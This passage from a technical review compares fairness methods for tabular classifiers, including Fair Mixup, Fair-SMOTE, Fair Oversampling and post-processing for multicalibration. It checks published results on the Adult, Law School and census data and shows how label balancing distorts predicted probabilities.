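where I is the identity matrix and D records every direction in which the average features move along the path. In symbols, D = ∫₀¹ uuᵀ dλ, where u is the rate at which the average features change at λ. The inverse shrinks the weights in all of these directions, and most where the movement is greatest. Chuang and Mroueh describe this as a new way of measuring distance in the feature space, in contrast to the removal of one direction.

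The two penalties are the same when the features are the raw columns. In that case the average row moves in a straight line from one group's average to the other's, so D equals ggᵀ and the two formulas give the same weights. The penalties differ only when some features are nonlinear functions of the columns, such as squares, products or the hidden units of a neural network.

Take three features: education, weekly hours and the square of age. Positive rows exceed negative rows by 1 on each of them. Men exceed women by 1 on hours only, and age has the same distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling. With r = 1 and s = 9, the weights are:

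| Feature | No fairness penalty | Plain gap penalty | Fair Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weekly hours | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Age squared | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

Both penalties nearly stop the model from using hours, the feature that differs between the groups. Fair Mixup also nearly stops it from using squared age, which averages 1 in both groups but only 0.5 halfway between them, because mixed rows vary less than real ones. As in the earlier example with identical groups, the model loses a useful feature that doesn't distinguish men from women. In a real network, the same mechanism could also suppress features that produce unfair scores on new rows. The algebra doesn't show which effect is larger.

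### Scores and decisions

Even a perfectly flat path guarantees only equal average scores, and selection rates can still differ. In an example from Chuang and Mroueh, 60% of people in one group score 1 and 40% score 0, while everyone in the other group scores 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model selects 60% of the first group and 100% of the second, a demographic parity gap of 40 points.

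To catch such cases, Chuang and Mroueh also average the gap in decisions over nine thresholds, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. At the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, the model selects everyone in the second group, and the gap is 0.4. At the other three it selects no one in that group, and the gap is 0.6. The average is

(6 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6) / 9 = 4.2 / 9 ≈ 0.47

Chuang and Mroueh give 0.5, which is correct only to one decimal place. By this stricter measure, Fair Mixup kept its advantage on Adult for demographic parity and roughly tied with the plain gap penalty for equalized odds.

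*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in general, the score gap is never larger than the average size of the gap in decisions across all thresholds from 0 to 1. A person who scores 0.6 passes 60% of those thresholds, so a group's average score equals its positive rate averaged over all of them. The score gap is therefore an average of gaps in decisions that can have opposite signs. In the example, the second group is 40 points ahead at 60% of thresholds and 60 points behind at the other 40%, so the gaps cancel exactly.

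This can happen in trained models too. Han and colleagues trained a neural network with the plain gap penalty on US survey data about employment. Men and women ended up with almost the same average score, but the distributions of their scores still differed, so moving the decision threshold could bring back a gap.

A small gap in average scores between groups limits the gap in decisions more tightly when every score is close to 0 or 1. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states that if all scores lie within γ of 0 or 1 and the score gap is at most ε, the gap in decisions is at most ε + γ. That bound is too small. If everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in the other scores 0.1, then γ = 0.1 and the score gap is 0.8, so the bound is 0.9, but the gap in decisions is 1. The correct bound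 is ε + 2γ, because each group's average score can differ from its positive rate by γ. With a score gap of 0.02 and all scores within 0.05 of 0 or 1, the gap in decisions is at most 0.12. On tables such as Adult, many people have scores in the middle, so γ is large and the bound is weak.

Khatti and colleagues also pass the scores through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the threshold before comparing groups. One such curve is 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (score − 0.5))), where a larger k makes it steeper. In the example with a constant score of 0.6, k = 10 raises the score gap from 0 to 0.13, and k = 50 raises it to 0.39, close to the true gap of 0.40. A very steep curve is almost flat away from the threshold, which could make training harder, but Khatti and colleagues had no such difficulty with their own optimisation method. The argument behind Fair Mixup works for any smooth score, so a user could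 apply the path penalty to the steepened scores, though Chuang and Mroueh did not try this.

Fair Mixup avoids a worse version of the problem. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examine penalties on quantities with no upper or lower limit, such as the distance from the decision boundary, where a few people far from the boundary can dominate a group's average. Fair Mixup's scores stay between 0 and 1, which limits each person's influence. But Yao and colleagues stress that a model can fully satisfy a constraint on a substitute for decisions and still violate demographic parity.

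### Is the assumed path too strict?

In *Adversarial Latent Feature Augmentation for Fairness*, Jung, Chai and Wang (2025) argue that Fair Mixup assumes a manifold, a continuous surface of plausible data, between the two groups, and that this assumption "could be too strict". They add that its path between the groups does not account for "unfair regions", where the model makes far more mistakes about one group than the other. Their method, ALFA, deliberately pushes a network's internal representations of people into such regions and then retrains the last layer on the shifted representations.

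The first part of the objection is only partly right. The inequality between gap and penalty holds for any smooth path from the real rows of one group to those of the other, even if the rows in between describe impossible people. An impossible row also does less harm here than in oversampling because it has no label. Realism still matters, because flattening the scores of rows coded as half husband may reduce accuracy without helping anyone.

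Chuang and Mroueh acknowledge that straight-line mixing can produce unrealistic examples. For images and text, they instead mix a network's internal representations, which should keep the mixtures closer to plausible examples. On Adult, they mix the raw rows because their two-layer network is too shallow to learn useful representations.

They also suggest optimal transport, which pairs the groups' rows to minimise the total distance between partners. This would remove the penalty on identical groups, since every row would pair with an identical one and the path between them would have zero length. Random pairing seems a more serious weakness than unrealistic rows, because it penalises a model that treats the groups identically.

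Experiments by Jung and colleagues also suggest that the path works reasonably well in practice. They tried three kinds of model on four tables and measured the equalized odds gap in the models' decisions. Fair Mixup had a smaller gap than ordinary training in 10 of the 12 combinations, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.09 with logistic regression, which has no internal representation to mix, and from 0.37 to 0.10 with a small neural network. The two exceptions were a deeper network on Adult and the same kind of network on COMPAS. They tried penalty strengths only up to 0.7 on these tables, so a stronger penalty might have worked in those two cases.

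The point about unfair regions is harder to answer, because Fair Mixup gives every part of the path equal weight, whether or not the model makes mistakes there. ALFA had a smaller equalized odds gap than Fair Mixup in all 12 combinations, and lower accuracy in only three. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that the path assumption caused Fair Mixup's larger gaps.

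## What happened on Adult Income and Law School

Researchers have tested most of these methods on Adult, while subgroup mixup's only real-data test used Law School. The papers report different metrics, and some leave out the demographic parity gap. It can usually be worked out from the error rates, using the equation from the first section. With the base rates and cell sizes of the cleaned Adult table, that equation becomes

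demographic parity gap ≈ 0.20 × (TPR − FPR) + 0.14 × TPR gap + 0.81 × FPR gap

Here TPR and FPR are the model's overall rates, and each gap is the men's rate minus the women's. The full table gives almost the same numbers. The false positive gap counts nearly six times as much as the true positive gap because three quarters of the people in Adult are low earners.

*LiLAW* (2025), a paper about training on noisy labels, reports results for a typical untreated model, a three-layer network with a TPR gap of 5.2 points, an FPR gap of 7.0 points and a parity gap of 17.1 points. The two error-rate gaps account for about 6 of the 17 points, and the groups' different base rates account for the other 11.

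### SMOTE and Fair-SMOTE on Adult

Chakraborty and colleagues compared ordinary SMOTE, which balances only the labels, with their own Fair-SMOTE, which balances all four cells and then deletes rows that fail the flip test. They dropped rows with missing values and turned continuous columns into categories, such as under 25 or not. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times and reported medians. These are the results for sex, with gaps in percentage points:

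| Model | Training data | TPR (recall) | FPR | Accuracy | TPR gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 0.42 | 0.07 | 83% | 24 | 21 |
| | SMOTE | 0.70 | 0.25 | 70% | 37 | 33 |
| | Fair-SMOTE | 0.71 | 0.25 | 73% | 2 | 3 |
| Random forest | Original | 0.51 | 0.06 | 83% | 17 | 17 |
| | SMOTE | 0.61 | 0.07 | 83% | 16 | 16 |
| | Fair-SMOTE | 0.69 | 0.20 | 78% | 4 | 10 |
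| Support vector machine | Original | 0.35 | 0.04 | 82% | 24 | 14 |
| | SMOTE | 0.71 | 0.19 | 78% | 52 | 42 |
| | Fair-SMOTE | 0.73 | 0.23 | 76% | 2 | 8 |

With logistic regression, SMOTE raised recall from 0.42 to 0.70 and widened the parity gap from 21 to 33 points. The model marked about 36% of all people as high earners, up from 16%. Part of the widening follows from the base rates. TPR − FPR rose from 0.35 to 0.45, which increased the first term of the equation from 7 to 9 points. The wider TPR gap added about 2 more points.

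The other 8 of the 12 extra points could only come from false positives. That explanation conflicts with another column in the same results, although it is plausible because about 85% of SMOTE's new high earners start from a man's row, and low-earning men resemble high-earning men more than low-earning women do. Chakraborty and colleagues report the average of the TPR and FPR gaps, which is 17 points for SMOTE. Since the TPR gap is 37 points, this average implies that women's false positive rate was 3 points higher than men's, which would make the parity gap about 12 points, not 33. The untreated model has the same problem, because its error rates imply a gap of about 10 points, not 21. Taking a separate median for each column could cause small mismatches but is unlikely to cause ones this large.

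The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because Dablain and colleagues found the same direction. In their tests on Adult, SMOTE raised the FPR gap of a logistic regression from 7 to 38 points and lowered the TPR gap from 32 to 27. Those figures imply that the parity gap grew from about 17 to 45 points, almost entirely because of false positives.

SMOTE doesn't always do this. In the random forest, it barely changed the false positive rate or the parity gap. Intharah and colleagues call the effect of oversampling on group fairness "not settled". They found health-care studies that compared group disparities before and after oversampling, and all but one reported smaller disparities afterwards. The other had mixed results. Adult is an unfavourable case for SMOTE because one group supplies most of the scarce class.

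### What Fair-SMOTE costs

Fair-SMOTE cut the TPR gap to between 2 and 4 points in all three models, but accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points. With logistic regression, accuracy fell to 73%, below the 75% a model would get by predicting low income for everyone. The model finds far more of the high earners than before, but only 51% of the people it labels as high earners actually are, down from 69%.

The parity gap of 3 points for logistic regression is probably wrong. TPR − FPR is 0.46, so the difference in base rates between the sexes would alone produce a gap of about 9 points. The total should lie between 6 and 12, depending on which sex the small remaining error-rate gaps favour. The forest's 10 points and the support vector machine's 8 fit the equation.

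A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Chakraborty and colleagues balanced the eight cells formed by sex, race and label, again using logistic regression. Recall was 0.71 and the false positive rate was 0.24, almost the same as before, but this time they report a parity gap of 9 points by sex and 8 by race, the latter down from 16. The TPR gaps were 5 points by sex and 3 by race. For logistic regression with Fair-SMOTE, 9 points is the better estimate of the parity gap by sex.

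Women probably did not gain at men's expense in these results. The overall share of positive predictions more than doubled, so both sexes must have received more of them. This differs from the usual pattern reported in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested Fair-SMOTE and seven other methods on five tables, including Adult, with four kinds of model. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of the tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. Larger improvements in fairness also went with larger losses for the advantaged group.

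### Fair Oversampling on Adult

Dablain and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to test Fair Oversampling, which makes the two labels equally common within each sex. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight. The last column below, which is not in their paper, comes from applying the equation for the full table to their error rates. It shows a range where the direction of a small gap is uncertain.

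| Model | Training data | Balanced accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Implied parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 67.7% | 31.9 | 7.3 | 17 |
| | SMOTE | 76.0% | 27.0 | 37.8 | 45 |
| | Fair Oversampling | 73.5% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 8 to 11 |
| Support vector machine | Original | 70.5% | 31.1 | 6.7 | 18 |
| | SMOTE | 80.4% | 32.6 | 29.3 | 40 |
| | Fair Oversampling | 79.4% | 6.0 | 2.5 | 10 to 13 |

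Balanced accuracy was 1 to 2.5 points lower than with SMOTE, and both error-rate gaps were much smaller. Balanced accuracy was higher than with the original data, but the models may have made more mistakes overall. A model that predicts low income for everyone has a balanced accuracy of 50% on Adult and an ordinary accuracy of 76%, so finding more high earners can raise balanced accuracy while lowering ordinary accuracy. Dablain and colleagues don't report ordinary accuracy, but Fair-SMOTE's results suggest that it fell.

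With logistic regression, reweighting did about as well on fairness as Fair Oversampling, with a TPR gap of 1.7 points and an FPR gap of 0.6. Its balanced accuracy was 69.4%, about 4 points lower. Reweighting doesn't make the two labels equally common, so the accuracy difference may come from the class balance rather than from the synthetic rows.

Dablain and colleagues also trained fairness-aware models on the enlarged table. With adversarial debiasing, balanced accuracy on Adult rose from 74.7% to 81.3%. The FPR gap fell from 6.6 to 2.4 points, but the TPR gap rose from 5.3 to 11.0. With exponentiated gradient reduction, which turns a fairness limit into a series of weighted training problems, balanced accuracy rose from 66.8% to 73.9% and both gaps stayed below 2 points. Oversampling can therefore supplement such methods, but a user should check both gaps afterwards.

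### Adult as a stream of rows

Lammers and colleagues tested Continuous Fair SMOTE on Adult's 48,842 rows, shuffled into ten random orders. They fed the model one row at a time, testing it on each row before training it on that row. They compared the method with C-SMOTE, which balances only the labels, and used the same kind of decision tree for both.

| Measure | C-SMOTE | Continuous Fair SMOTE |
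|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| Recall | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| TPR gap | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| FPR gap | 22.3 | 12.4 |
| Parity gap | 30.8 | 20.2 |

These figures agree closely. The equation gives 31 points for C-SMOTE and 20 to 21 for the fair version. By this equation, most of the improvement came from the smaller FPR gap, which removed about 8 points, while the smaller TPR gap removed about 1. The base-rate term hardly changed, going from 11 points to 10.

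The remaining gap of 20 points is close to the 19.5-point difference in base rates. Lammers and colleagues argue that a fair classifier should keep the disparity already in the data when that disparity is justified. But about half of the remaining gap comes from low-earning men being more likely than low-earning women to get a false positive, so its similar size doesn't mean that the model reproduces the data faithfully.

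It's unclear why the FPR gap stayed much larger than in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests. The coarser columns in those tests may have left the models with fewer ways to distinguish men from women. A tree trained on one row at a time also works differently from a logistic regression fitted to the whole table.

In a second test, Lammers and colleagues used ensembles of trees and compared their method with FABBOO, a boosting method that moves its decision boundary to meet a chosen fairness target. When FABBOO aimed for demographic parity, its parity gap was 0.2 points, compared with 20.8 for Continuous Fair SMOTE, and its balanced accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 79.2%. But FABBOO's TPR gap was 18.4 points, compared with 2.3 for Continuous Fair SMOTE, and its FPR gap was 9.4 points. Both of FABBOO's gaps must have favoured women, because its parity gap was near zero. On Adult, FABBOO is therefore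 the better choice for equal selection rates, but not for giving high earners of both sexes equal chances.

Adult is an easy test for a streaming method in one respect, because the shuffled stream doesn't change over time. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method adapts when the cells grow or shrink.

### Fair Mixup and Fair-CDA

Chuang and Mroueh tested the Fair Mixup penalty on Adult with a two-layer network that had 200 hidden units. They retrained it ten times, each time on a new random split of 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test rows. They varied the strength of the penalty and plotted the gap in average scores against average precision, which is the share of high earners among people scored above a threshold, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Scoring people at random would give an average precision of about 0.25 on Adult.

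For demographic parity, Fair Mixup had a better trade-off on the test rows than the plain gap penalty or adversarial debiasing, though the plain penalty was better on the training rows. For equalized odds, Fair Mixup's advantage on the test rows was slight. Chuang and Mroueh also compared models with similar average precision by tracing their average scores along the path from one sex to the other. Fair Mixup's scores stayed the flattest, and its gap was the smallest.

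The results appear only as plots, so it's hard to tell how large the advantage was. It's also hard to compare with the gaps above, which are in decisions rather than scores. Jung and colleagues measured decisions and found that Fair Mixup narrowed the equalized odds gap on Adult with two of their three models.

*Fair-CDA* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of a path between groups. The network separates its internal representation into features that predict sex and features that don't. During training, it moves only the sex-predictive features towards the other sex, by random amounts, and learns to keep its prediction the same. This should disturb useful information less than mixing whole rows.

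On Adult, Sun and colleagues report that Fair-CDA improved fairness by 86.3% in relative terms with no loss of accuracy, which would cut a gap to about a seventh of its size. Fair-CDA was the only method compared whose average precision stayed above that of ordinary training under both fairness measures. However, they took the other methods' results from Chuang and Mroueh's paper instead of rerunning them, and they tuned one of Fair-CDA's settings on Adult. Differences in the network or the data split could therefore explain part of the advantage.

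Sun and colleagues checked that the altered features behave as intended. A classifier that identified people's sex from the original features with 86.8% accuracy predicted the opposite sex for all 1,000 altered examples. They also checked the labels, because Fair-CDA partly relabels the altered examples with an earlier version of the model. They found 208 pairs of people in the training data who were identical except for their sex and their income label. Changing a person's sex-related features should therefore change the predicted label, and it did in 258 of 416 cases (62%), which is better than chance but far from reliable.

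*FairContrast* trains a network to represent chosen pairs of rows similarly. On Adult, it was more accurate than the methods it was compared with for parity gaps up to 7.5 points. Its parity figures are the worst of five runs, a stricter standard than the averages most papers report. These results also appear mostly as plots.

### Subgroup mixup on Law School

Navarro and colleagues used a version of Law School with 20,100 students and seven features. The label is whether the student passes the bar exam, and the protected attribute is race, coded as white or non-white. They trained a random forest and created new rows by mixing non-white students who passed with non-white students who failed. No new row combined a white student with a non-white one, so the experiment didn't test cross-group mixing.

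Subgroup mixup had the smallest demographic parity gap of the methods compared, clearly smaller than adversarial debiasing's. It lost a little accuracy but was still more accurate than ordinary mixup. Navarro and colleagues show these results only in a plot and don't give a table of numbers or report error rates for each group.

The improvement in parity is surprising because the new rows should lower the non-white pass rate in the training data. With a symmetric λ, mixing across classes produces about as many passes as fails. In the version of Law School that Le Quy and colleagues describe, 72% of non-white students pass. If Navarro and colleagues doubled the size of the table, as they did in their simulations, the non-white pass rate in training would fall to about 53%, while the white rate stayed at 92%. One would expect a model trained on these rows to predict more failures among non-white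 students and so widen the gap. Without the error rates, it's impossible to tell why the gap narrowed instead.

### Accuracy when nearly everyone passes

About 89% of the students in Law School pass, so accuracy says little about whether a model can recognise the students who fail. Compare these three models, which have invented error rates:

| Model | Fails it finds | Passes it wrongly marks as fails | Accuracy | Parity gap |
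|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts "pass" for everyone | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0 |
| Careful | 50% | 5% | 90% | 9 |
| Less careful | 50% | 10% | 86% | 8 |

The careful model finds half of all failures but is only 1 point more accurate than a model that finds none. Its error rates are the same for both groups, yet it has a parity gap of 9 points because non-white students fail more often. Moving from this model towards the one that finds no failures would improve parity and slightly reduce accuracy, which is the pattern that Navarro and colleagues report. Subgroup mixup may have done better than that, but accuracy and parity aren't enough to tell without the share of failing students that the model finds in each group.

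Predicting failure on this table is hard in any case. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) fits a logistic regression to the same survey, using test scores, grades, socioeconomic status, gender and race. Only about 3% of white students have a predicted pass probability below 90%, so at the usual threshold of 50%, such a model would predict "pass" for almost every white student.

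*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) reports a more troubling result. Scores from a model trained to predict who passes the bar predicted students' race better than they predicted passing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for race and 0.76 for passing. Among the three quarters of students with the highest scores, 95% passed, but the pass rate was also high among students overall.

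### Weaknesses of the two tables

Adult's $50,000 threshold affects every result above. Ding and colleagues varied it from $6,000 to $70,000 and found that the threshold changed how well each fairness method they tried worked. They didn't test row mixing, and none of the mixing papers varied the threshold. The effect could be large, since a lower threshold would put many more women in the high-income cell and leave less imbalance for oversampling to correct.

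The threshold also makes ordinary models unusually accurate on women in Adult. Ding and colleagues found the same for Black people (91.4% accuracy, against 85% overall), although models tend to be less accurate on disadvantaged groups. A method that finds more high-earning women will usually lose some of this accuracy, so a drop for women on Adult doesn't necessarily mean the method failed.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the prediction task contrived, since predicting whether someone's income exceeds $50,000 has little social use. It also notes that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. Some people labelled as low earners therefore probably earn more than $50,000, and any synthetic row made from them repeats the error.

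Law School has a more realistic outcome but covers only part of the population. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, the survey includes about 23,000 of the roughly 40,000 students who started law school in 1991. All of them had been admitted, so the data can't show how a model would perform on rejected applicants. Le Quy and colleagues define the label as passing on the first try, while the other paper's version records passing on the first or second attempt.

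Both datasets have few examples for some combinations of group and label, which makes error rates for those groups imprecise. On Adult, the true positive rate for women, which is measured only on high earners, has a standard error of just over 1 percentage point even with cross-validation, and about 2.5 points on a single test set with a fifth of the rows. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) computes confidence intervals for both datasets and finds wider ones for equal opportunity on Adult, where positive labels are scarcer. On Law School, negative labels are scarce instead, and a fifth of the rows include only about 180 non-white students who failed.

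### What the experiments establish together

The best-supported result is that balancing the cells narrows the equal opportunity gap on Adult. Three research groups found this with five kinds of model, and the remaining TPR gaps ranged from about 1.5 to 6 points. Given the sampling error, differences of a point or two between these methods mean little.

The parity gap is harder to remove. In the models trained on the whole table, a gap of 8 to 13 points remained after Fair-SMOTE or Fair Oversampling, excluding the doubtful figure of 3. This is about what the equation predicts for a reasonably accurate model with equal error rates. Adding more rows in the same proportions wouldn't remove it. FABBOO removed it by giving women higher rates of both true and false positives.

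It is much less certain that the interpolation itself helps. Fair-SMOTE changes the balance of the cells, creates synthetic rows and deletes suspect ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues didn't compare it with copying or reweighting rows to reach the same balance. Dablain and colleagues included reweighting, but with a different class balance. Ma and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between full balancing with weights and full balancing with SMOTE, but on simulated data and COMPAS. Repeating it on Adult would require only the four cell weights given earlier.

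## Several groups, very small groups and distorted probabilities

The experiments on Adult and Law School compare two groups and evaluate yes-or-no decisions. Many real tables have dozens of overlapping groups, some with only a few people, and many users act on the predicted probability itself. A lender, for example, may charge one interest rate at a 5% risk of default and another at 20%. Small gaps in decisions between men and women don't guarantee accurate probabilities for disabled members of a small racial group.

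### Multicalibration

A model is calibrated if about 60% of the people to whom it gives a 60% chance turn out to have a positive label, and likewise for every other predicted probability. Multicalibration requires this within each of many groups. It can be checked by sorting a group's predictions into ten bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of positive labels. The largest difference is the group's violation. If 100 disabled people have predictions averaging 63% and 50 of them have jobs, the violation is at least 13 percentage points.

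Multicalibration conflicts with demographic parity. If a model is calibrated for a group, its average prediction for that group equals the group's base rate, so on Adult its average scores keep the 19.5-point difference in base rates between men and women. A penalty that pulls the average scores together, like the one in the parity version of Fair Mixup, therefore pulls the model away from multicalibration.

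### Thirteen methods on eighty tasks

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) tested mixup and Fair Mixup by this standard. It used recent US census surveys to predict whether a person has a job and whether a person earns more than the state's median income, for each of ten states in each of four years, giving 80 tasks. The groups were racial groups, disabled people, and the disabled members of each racial group, up to 81 in all. Across the employment tables, the smallest group averaged 28.5 people.

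Fair Mixup combines training batches balanced by group, interpolation between groups, and a penalty on the path between them. Halevy and colleagues trained neural networks with different combinations of these components to find out which one matters.

| Methods | Balanced batches | Mixed rows | Fairness penalty | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | | | |
| Balanced batches only | yes | | | |
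| Plain mixup | | yes | | |
| Balanced mixup (3 versions) | yes | yes | | |
| Fair Mixup (4 versions) | yes | yes | yes | |
| Post-processing (2 versions) | | | | yes |
| Plain mixup with post-processing | | yes | | yes |

Half the rows in a balanced batch come from one group and half from everyone else. The balanced mixup versions apply the ordinary loss to the mixed rows, so comparing them with Fair Mixup isolates the effect of its penalty. Two of the four Fair Mixup versions use the original penalties, for demographic parity and equalized odds. The other two penalise differences in prediction error.

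The stronger version of post-processing sets aside a quarter of the training data. It picks a group, finds the bin with the largest average error and, if that error exceeds 1 point, shifts every prediction in the bin to remove it. It repeats this until no group has a bin with an average error above 1 point, then applies the same list of shifts to predictions for new people.

The score for each method is the average of two percentage changes from ordinary training:

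score = ½ × (% rise in balanced accuracy + % fall in the worst group's violation)

These are the scores for five of the thirteen methods, averaged over ten runs on each of 40 tables. Every setting includes disabled people as a group. Settings with racial groups also include the disabled members of those groups.

| Task and groups | Plain mixup | Balanced batches only | Fair Mixup (parity) | Post-processing | Mixup with post-processing |
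|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: all groups | 2.9 | −2.7 | −3.4 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Employment: larger racial groups | 3.1 | −2.4 | −2.2 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Employment: smaller racial groups | 2.6 | −4.3 | −5.2 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Employment: disability only | −23.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | −15.3 | −29.3 |
| Employment: rarest racial group | 2.0 | −3.8 | −5.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Income: all groups | 1.2 | −3.0 | −3.3 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
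| Income: larger racial groups | 1.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Income: smaller racial groups | 3.1 | −11.1 | −10.8 | −6.6 | −2.2 |
| Income: disability only | 3.2 | −12.3 | −10.1 | −17.8 | −11.4 |
| Income: rarest racial group | 1.6 | −6.3 | −7.7 | 8.3 | 13.1 |

Plain mixup gained between 1% and 3% in nine of the ten settings. All four versions of Fair Mixup gained 0.6% to 3.8% in the employment task with disability as the single group, and lost 2% to 12% in every other setting. The employment setting is the closest to the use Fair Mixup was designed for, a single large group.

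Mixup with post-processing scored 9% to 14% in seven of the eight settings with several groups. The exception, income with smaller racial groups, combines two different tests, because 28 of its 40 tables had no racial group small enough to include and so tested only disability. Most of the gain came from post-processing. Adding mixup changed the score by 0 to 5 points across the eight settings.

### What the combined score hides

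Averaging the two percentages gives them equal weight. Yet a 1% loss of balanced accuracy is about 0.8 points across the whole test set, whereas a 1% fall in the worst violation can mean that the error in one bin of one tiny group fell from 67.4 points to 66.7.

Balanced accuracy changed by at most about 1% in this study, so the scores almost entirely reflect differences in calibration. In the employment task with all groups, plain mixup scored 6 points higher than Fair Mixup despite having lower balanced accuracy (81.6% against 82.0%).

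The worst violation is also very noisy. Suppose a bin contains one person, and the model correctly predicts a 65% chance that they have a job. They either have a job or don't, so the measured error is 35 or 65 points. Eighty-one groups with ten bins each give 810 bins, many of them nearly empty, and the score depends on the worst one. With all groups, the average worst violation was 67 points for ordinary training and 53 for mixup with post-processing, and even a perfect model would have much of that error.

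Mixup could lower the measured calibration error just by making predictions less extreme. If the model gives someone without a job an 80% chance of having one instead of 90%, the error in a one-person bin falls by 10 points, whether or not the new prediction is better founded.

Plain mixup ignores groups, so the same trained networks scored +2.9% when judged on the worst of all the groups and −23.2% when judged only on disabled people. Mixup makes predictions less extreme, which might help explain the −23.2%. Disabled people are a large group, about 26,000 per employment table, and ordinary training already gave fairly well-calibrated predictions for them. Making those predictions less extreme would make them worse. But by the same argument, mixup should also have caused a loss on the income task, where it gained 3.2%.

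The −23.2% is doubtful. Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.9% in that setting, so a score that low implies that the violation for disabled people rose by about 46%. But the extended version of the paper lists a raw violation of 0.121 for both ordinary training and mixup. Percentages averaged over 40 tables needn't match the change in the averages exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 46 points. The published scores don't match the raw violations in six of the ten settings. They match in employment with all groups and in the last three income settings, where plain mixup gained and balanced batches lost.

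### Did the balanced batches do the harm?

Halevy and colleagues conclude that interpolation helped and that balancing the batches probably hurt. They base this on plain mixup doing well without balanced batches, while nearly everything that used them did badly. They suggest that a network trained on balanced batches learns less about the majority.

However, balancing the groups also increased the amount of training. Ordinary training updated the network 1,000 times, while balanced training updated it 1,000 times for each group, or up to 81,000 times in total. Some of the balanced mixup versions made several times more updates. A member of a group with 20 training rows could appear in 1,000 batches or more, compared with a handful in ordinary training. A network can memorise 20 people with that much repetition, which usually makes its predictions overconfident.

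With disability as the only group, both methods made the same number of updates, so the comparison was fairer. Balanced batches scored +2.1% on employment and −12.3% on income, so balancing can do harm even without extra training, but it doesn't always. Disabled people are 15% of the employment data and 7% of the income data, so raising them to half of every batch distorts the income data more.

The case for interpolation is weaker than the case against balancing. One version of balanced mixup adds mixed rows to the same kind of batches that the method with balanced batches only uses. Adding them lowered the score in seven of ten settings, with changes ranging from −1.6 to +2.4 points. Plain mixup also differs from the balanced versions by training only on mixed rows, while they train on real rows and give the mixed ones a smaller weight. Replacing the ordinary loss on mixed rows with the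 parity penalty moved the score by less than 1 point in either direction. Halevy and colleagues tried only two penalty strengths, 0.25 and 0.5, and chose between them on one state and year.

The gains from post-processing are also uncertain. Halevy and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues in which post-processing did not improve the worst group's calibration for neural networks on tabular data. That study had at most 15 groups, each making up at least 0.5% of the population, so it had far fewer near-empty bins.

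### How balancing distorts probabilities

Halevy and colleagues balanced group membership. Methods such as Fair-SMOTE and Fair Oversampling also balance the labels within each group, which changes the probabilities directly. For a woman with features x, Bayes' rule gives

odds of high income = (odds among all women) × (frequency of x among high-earning women ÷ frequency of x among low-earning women)

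Perfect synthetic rows do not change the second factor. Balancing raises the first factor for women from 0.123 to 1, which multiplies every woman's odds by 8.15. Men's overall odds rise from 0.436 to 1, a factor of 2.29.

A common repair divides everybody's odds by one number, the factor for the whole table. On Adult that is 37,155 / 11,687 = 3.18. Women's odds are then still 2.56 times too high, and men's are 28% too low:

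| True probability | Person | After balancing | After the common correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Woman | 67% | 39% |
| 20% | Man | 36% | 15% |
| 50% | Woman | 89% | 72% |
| 50% | Man | 70% | 42% |

Before the correction, the model overestimates everyone's chances. Afterwards it still overestimates women's but underestimates men's. Dividing women's uncorrected odds by 8.15 and men's by 2.29 would fix the estimates for both groups, but the user would need to know each person's sex at prediction time. If the model isn't given the sex column, the distortion varies with the other features, and even a separate divisor for each sex won't remove it.

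Logistic regression behaves much as this algebra predicts. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) found that balancing the labels made models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome and did not improve how well they ranked people. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports a similar pattern on real clinical tables with several kinds of model. In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE worsened the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, in 470 of 636 combinations of dataset and model. Yet none of the 71 studies they audited reported a measure of calibration.

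Tree ensembles are less predictable. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five tables, including 8,000 rows of Adult. Liu measured expected calibration error, the average difference between predictions and outcomes over ten bins, weighted by the number of people in each. On Adult it was 2.2 points with the original data, 2.4 with SMOTE, 5.0 with copied rows and 12.3 after discarding majority rows. All three resampling methods made the labels equally common, so the algebra implies a similar distortion for each, but SMOTE added little calibration error.

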